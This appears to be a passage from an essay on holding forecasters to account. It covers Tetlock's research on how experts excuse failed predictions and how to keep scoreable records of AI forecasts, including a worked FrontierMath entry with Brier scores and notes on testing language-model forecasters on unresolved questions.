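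The two problems can also build on each other. An expert who misremembers the forecast has a smaller miss to explain, so a modest excuse is enough. In the example, an expert who thinks confidence should drop by 7 points can avoid the whole drop by deciding the event was a bit of a fluke.

### When an excuse is a good one

Tetlock warns against treating every defense as bias. An expert who says the 1991 coup could have succeeded may be right. If a forecast depended on a condition that never came about, the reputational bet is void and the expert has no reason to update. The hedgehogs' 19 percent would then understate how well they updated, because the calculation would have included changes that some of them had no reason to make.

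A sincere belief that single events reveal little is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Shocks and luck also help forecasts come true, so an expert who held that belief should discount successes as well as failures. But when hedgehogs were right, they changed their views by 80 percent of the prescribed amount.

Experts who say that a failed forecast almost came true should accept the same excuse from rivals, but almost none of Tetlock's experts did. Experts should also admit when their successful forecasts nearly failed, and Tetlock found resistance to this too. In related surveys, he gave specialists in history and world politics close-call counterfactuals that threatened their theories. For example, the theory that states band together against any country that becomes too powerful suggests that Hitler was bound to lose. One counterfactual that threatens this theory is that Germany would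 have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring, the head of its air force, had kept bombing British airbases and radar stations.

Experts who believed a theory were more skeptical of the counterfactuals that threatened it. They seldom denied that the first step could have happened, and more often argued that other forces would have led to much the same outcome in the long run. Experts with a high need for closure were especially likely to resist these counterfactuals. The skeptics may have been right, since these surveys cannot show what would have followed a German victory. But someone who thinks that small accidents in 1940 would not have mattered in the long run needs a reason to think that they would have mattered in Moscow in 1991.

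Tetlock calls the opposite habit "self-subversion", a term he takes from the economist Albert Hirschman. For example, a liberal who dislikes Reagan might admit that the Soviet Union could still exist if Reagan had not been president, and a conservative might admit that it could have collapsed without him. Tetlock says this habit is integral to the thinking of "superforecasters", the best performers in his later tournaments. That fits his findings about foxes, though in the talk he supports the claim with examples rather than data.

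Hedgehogs reasonably argue that a challenge to well-established knowledge deserves extra scrutiny, just as a scientist would closely examine a claimed perpetual motion machine. Even under extra scrutiny, strong evidence should count for more than weak evidence. The summary of Tetlock's book reports that hedgehogs responded less than foxes to the quality of new evidence against their beliefs, so high standards do not fully explain their resistance.

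Tetlock also tested the excuses by changing the scoring. If hedgehogs had many near misses, partial credit for them should bring their accuracy closer to that of foxes. Partial credit did narrow the gap, because hedgehogs had more misses to claim credit for, but only implausibly large amounts closed it. Adjusting for question difficulty and for bold forecasts that came true did not close the gap.

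An example shows why near-miss credit has to be so large for a hedgehog to match a fox. Suppose a hedgehog gave a hardline takeover in Moscow an 80 percent chance and a fox gave it 10 percent. No takeover happened, so their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.01. If a scorer counts the failed coup as a partial takeover, worth 0.2 instead of 0, the hedgehog's score falls to 0.36 and the fox's stays at 0.01, because 0.1 is as far from 0.2 as it is from 0. The hedgehog draws level only if the failed coup counts as 0.45, which seems generous for a coup that collapsed within three days.

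### Testing claims about the past

Nobody can rerun the 1991 coup attempt to see how often it succeeds. But claims about how close it came often imply something about what the plotters, soldiers and politicians did, and new evidence can test that. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, proposes that historians write down what they expect unseen documents to show and then compare these "retrodictions" with the documents once they become available.

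Their method tests claims about what happened, not about what might have happened. For example, an expert who says the coup almost succeeded could predict that military records will show most commanders near Moscow were ready to obey the plotters. If the records show that most had already refused, the near-miss defense becomes much weaker. If most were ready, it becomes stronger, though someone could still argue that the coup would have failed for other reasons.

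Historians already make such predictions implicitly. Gill and colleagues describe a historian who concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively stopped being an issue in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew closer. Documents from both countries later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades, and Britain still has not paid them. More deliberately, the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth published specific predictions about what Soviet archives would reveal about the country's retreat at the end of the Cold War.

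Researchers can add predictions like these to an article, or publish them before they visit an archive. They can also look for implied predictions in older books, which takes little effort, but writers who made vague claims can easily make excuses for them. Gill and colleagues think tournaments are the most promising way to learn general lessons. Organizers who have seen newly released documents would ask many historians to predict the contents and state how confident they are. Britain's National Archives would be a convenient source, since it holds back many government files for twenty years and researchers often know which files exist.

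Retrodiction could help test several of the seven defenses. Documents might show whether a forecast's condition was met or whether a shock came from outside. They cannot show whether overestimating the Soviet threat was the right mistake, because that depends on how bad each kind of error would have been. Some evidence will also never appear, since wars destroy archives and plotters have reason not to keep records.

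No one yet knows whether foxes would be better than hedgehogs at predicting the past. Gill and colleagues suggest starting with well-known hedgehogs such as the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm, who thought his worldview helped him understand history, though his critics thought it clouded his judgment. Hobsbawm expected the opening of the Soviet archives to make an enormous amount of earlier writing about the USSR worthless, but Gill and colleagues would rather keep that writing and score it.

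## How to keep records of forecasts about AI

To score Hobsbawm, someone would have to infer his predictions from books he never meant to be scored. People who forecast AI today can save later readers that trouble.

The writer Benjamin Todd scores both loose and precise forecasts of his own in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which looks back over 18 months of AI forecasts. In March 2025 he published rough numbers for what AI might do by the end of 2026. He could later say only that about three were on track and "three or four" were too slow. That August he joined a forecasting panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, describes the panel as gathering monthly forecasts from 339 experts. Todd gave the panel numbers with ranges, so he could count three forecasts inside his ranges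 and two that were much too low.

Even that count was early, because Todd wrote in October 2026 and two of his three successes were forecasts for the end of the year. If a forecast is about the best score reached by a certain date, reviewers may see early that it was too low, because the best score never falls, but they can't tell that it was too high until the deadline. Early reviews will therefore tend to find more forecasts that were too low than too high. Todd's two misses are too large for this to matter much, but a record should give a scoring date, and reviewers should not score unresolved forecasts before then.

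### What Todd's 32 percent meant

Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026.

The 32 percent is a predicted score, meaning that Todd expected AI to solve about a third of the problems. He was 62 percentage points too low, but the Brier score does not apply because it measures the accuracy of probabilities. Todd also gave a 7 percent probability that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, his Brier score for that forecast is (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86.

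A single predicted score doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Someone who writes 32 might be almost certain of a score between 30 and 35, or might find anything from 15 to 70 believable. A range can show this uncertainty, as can separate probabilities that the score will pass 50 percent and 80 percent.

The record should also include the benchmark's version. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, replaced the original version in June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores are higher on the new version. A model can lose a point for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong, so some of the rise from 40 to 94 percent may have come from corrections to the test. This makes the size of Todd's error uncertain, but his forecast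 was too low either way, because the score had passed 32 percent before the new version existed.

The scoring rule matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that the best single run in October 2025 solved 29 percent of the problems, but 57 percent had been solved at least once by some model. AI had therefore not yet reached Todd's 32 percent if the rule counts the best single run, but had passed it long before if the rule counts every problem that any model has solved.

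### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Other records partly support Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI's progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the expert panel, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. But its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across 38 questions on many subjects.

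A survey of 421 people who mostly expected rapid progress had better results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark | 62% | 82% |
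| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This group overestimated two of the five and was almost exactly right about FrontierMath. The revenue question also shows why a record should include the starting figure. The survey gave it as $4.7 billion, but part of that figure was months old, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the old figure accounts for only a small part of the miss.

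The best-known forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes far more capable. The team's follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reports that events are moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted. The scenario underestimated revenue, though. Todd notes that it gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

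### Rules that limit excuses

Writing down a probability stops a forecaster from later remembering 20 percent as 70. The date also matters because the evidence changes. While the 421 people were answering the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2 to 24 percent, so a forecast of 40 percent was much bolder before the announcement than after it. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that forecasts submitted after the announcement were generally more bullish.

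To limit the excuse that only the timing was off, forecasters can give probabilities for several dates. Tetlock and colleagues did this in 1988 and 1997, when they asked how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. These probabilities are cumulative, so they can never fall as the period gets longer. If the chance is the same every year, then:

chance within T years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^T

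An event with a 10 percent chance of happening each year has a 41 percent chance of happening within five years and a 65 percent chance within ten. Many of the forecasters seem to have raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. With AI, the yearly chance may be rising, so this calculation is only a rough check.

A forecast's conditions need the same care. The latest forecasts from the *AI 2027* team assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed it down, the team could fairly say that the condition had failed. Without such a slowdown, it would still be hard to prove that companies had gone as fast as they could. A condition such as "no government stops the training of large models for more than three months" is easier to check. If the entry also says that no other surprise will excuse a miss, it is harder to blame an outside shock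 later.

A forecaster should also say how likely the condition is. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who each gave an 18 percent chance that North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thought the regime had a 20 percent chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90 percent chance of getting the bomb. The other thought it had a 90 percent chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20 percent chance of getting the bomb. Their forecasts would get the same score, although only the second person understood how durable the regime was.

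Forecasters need to define a near miss before they know the outcome. When Tetlock and colleagues scored the old nuclear forecasts in 2022, they also rescored them as if Iran had built a bomb. The specialists' lead over the other forecasters rose only from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. That is reassuring, but the researchers chose Iran after they knew the outcome. Someone forecasting a benchmark score can decide in advance to record a shortfall of less than five points as a near miss and a success by less than five points as a narrow success.

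No rule for a single entry can deal with the excuse of bad luck. That takes many forecasts, scored together.

### Entries that strangers can score

Tetlock and colleagues also asked about the chance of nuclear war by 2097, so whoever finishes scoring those forecasts will probably never have met the forecasters. The researchers use a "clairvoyance test" for such questions: someone who could see the future should be able to answer without asking what the question means. In their question about nuclear powers, a country counted only if it had made an official declaration and conducted at least one verifiable test explosion. These criteria were clear enough to use decades later, although the researchers still had to consider whether India should have counted before its 1998 tests.

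In the stored forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists did no better than non-specialists on changes to national borders. The samples included only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

The probability scale in Expert Political Judgment was a mistake. It went up in steps of 10 points, and the researchers told people to round very small chances down to zero, so 65 percent of the answers were zero. Nobody can now tell whether a zero meant one in a million or 4 percent. Forecasts of AI catastrophes need a finer scale, because the difference between such chances matters a great deal.

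The measure a forecast relies on can also disappear, so an entry should include a rule for that case. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, which left the question without an answer.

Rivals' forecasts belong in the record in their own words, because a record-keeper's memory or a journalist's summary may otherwise replace what they said. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says there were substantial errors in news reports about its authors' forecasts. The post distinguishes the date by which its authors think a milestone is 50 percent likely from the date their model produces when every input is set to its median value. The two dates can differ, and the headline "experts now expect 2030" could refer to either.

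The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report that had presented panelists' predictions of other panelists' answers as plain probabilities, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Keeping the exact question beside each answer makes such errors easier to find.

Forecasters should add revisions below the original forecast, never overwrite it. If someone raises a forecast from 30 to 90 percent a week before the event happens, a record showing only the 90 percent makes them look far more perceptive than they were.

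### A worked entry

The entry below applies all these rules. The forecaster and probabilities are invented, but the benchmark and its scores are real. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* divides the original problems into 300 easier ones, called Tiers 1–3, and 50 harder ones. All but a few are private.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | October 20, 2025 |
| Question | Will an AI model score at least 50% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3? |
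| Version and scoring | February 2025 version, private problems, best single run reported by Epoch AI |
| Best score so far | 29% |
| Probability | 10% by the end of 2025, 30% by the end of June 2026, 56% by the end of 2026, 80% by the end of 2027 |
| Condition | No government stops the release of new models for over three months (97% likely). Other surprises don't count. |
| If the test changes | Use the problems that stay the same. If none do, the question is void. |
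| Near miss | 45% or more, but under 50%. Flag it, but don't change the score. |
| My view (60% confident) | "The faster progress since 2024 will continue." If so, 80% by the end of 2026. |
| Rival's view, as the rival wrote it | "Scores will level off once models have solved the easier problems." If so, 20% by the end of 2026. |
| Revision, February 1, 2026 | 75% by the end of 2026, because the best score has reached 40.7% |

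The 56 percent comes from weighting the two views, 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20.

In June 2026 Epoch AI changed the test and announced a score of 87 percent on the new Tiers 1–3. Under the rule about changes, this score settles a question about the old version. The new set has about 285 private problems, so the model failed about 37. At least 162 of the private problems had stayed the same. Even if all 37 failures were among those, the model solved 125 of them, or 77 percent. Without the rule, the answer would be unclear, because 125 is only 43 percent of the 290 private problems in the old version.

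The forecaster's Brier scores for the four dates are 0.01, 0.49, 0.19 and 0.04. The 0.49 comes from thinking that success by June was unlikely, and saying "I always thought it would happen by 2027" does not change that score. The forecaster's confidence in their own view should rise from 60 to 86 percent.

The revision improves the score only from the day it was made. The original forecast of 56 percent stood for 104 days and the revised forecast of 75 percent for 131, which gives an average daily Brier score of 0.12. Overwriting the original would have lowered the recorded score to 0.06.

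Before opening the entry for a past forecast, the forecaster should write down what they remember predicting. If they remember 56 percent as 70, their recall error is 14 points. They should also do this for some forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown, to provide the comparison that Tetlock's recall test lacked. If the forecast was a score, they can check how far their memory has moved towards the result. For example, if Todd remembered his prediction of 32 as 50 and the actual score was 94, his memory would have moved 18 of the 62 points between the prediction and the result.

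### Does keeping score help?

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied 2,860 of its forecasters over three years. On average, they were 65.4 percent confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time. The gap was about 2 points, compared with an average of 12 in Tetlock's first study.

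Scoring may partly explain why the tournament's forecasters were well calibrated, but the comparison cannot show how much, because it had no unscored group. The forecasters were well calibrated from the start and did not improve with more years of experience. The questions also differed. Tetlock's experts were only about 3 points overconfident about short-term events outside their specialty, but more than 20 points overconfident about long-term events inside it.

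The evidence for training is stronger, because Moore and colleagues assigned it at random. Among people who worked alone, an hour of training cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0. Todd's experience fits the idea that feedback helps too, though he is one person judging his own forecasts. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected two mistakes in how he extrapolated AI progress, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

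None of this shows whether scoring improves memory. A well-calibrated forecaster can still misremember old forecasts, and the reviews of AI forecasts described above compare written predictions with outcomes, not with what people remember predicting. The evidence for giving AI forecasters a recall test therefore comes from the older studies of students and political experts. The test is worth doing because it takes only a few minutes and can show forecasters whether they have the same bias.

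Forecasts by language models need a different safeguard, which is to test the models on events that have not happened yet. If researchers test a model on a question from last year, its training data may already contain the answer, or a search tool may find it, so a high score could reflect knowledge of the outcome rather than skill at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that most claims that bots match the best humans rest on questions that had already been resolved, and that live tests, on questions still open, have not reliably reproduced those results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest live test, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Bots may now be about as good as the professionals.
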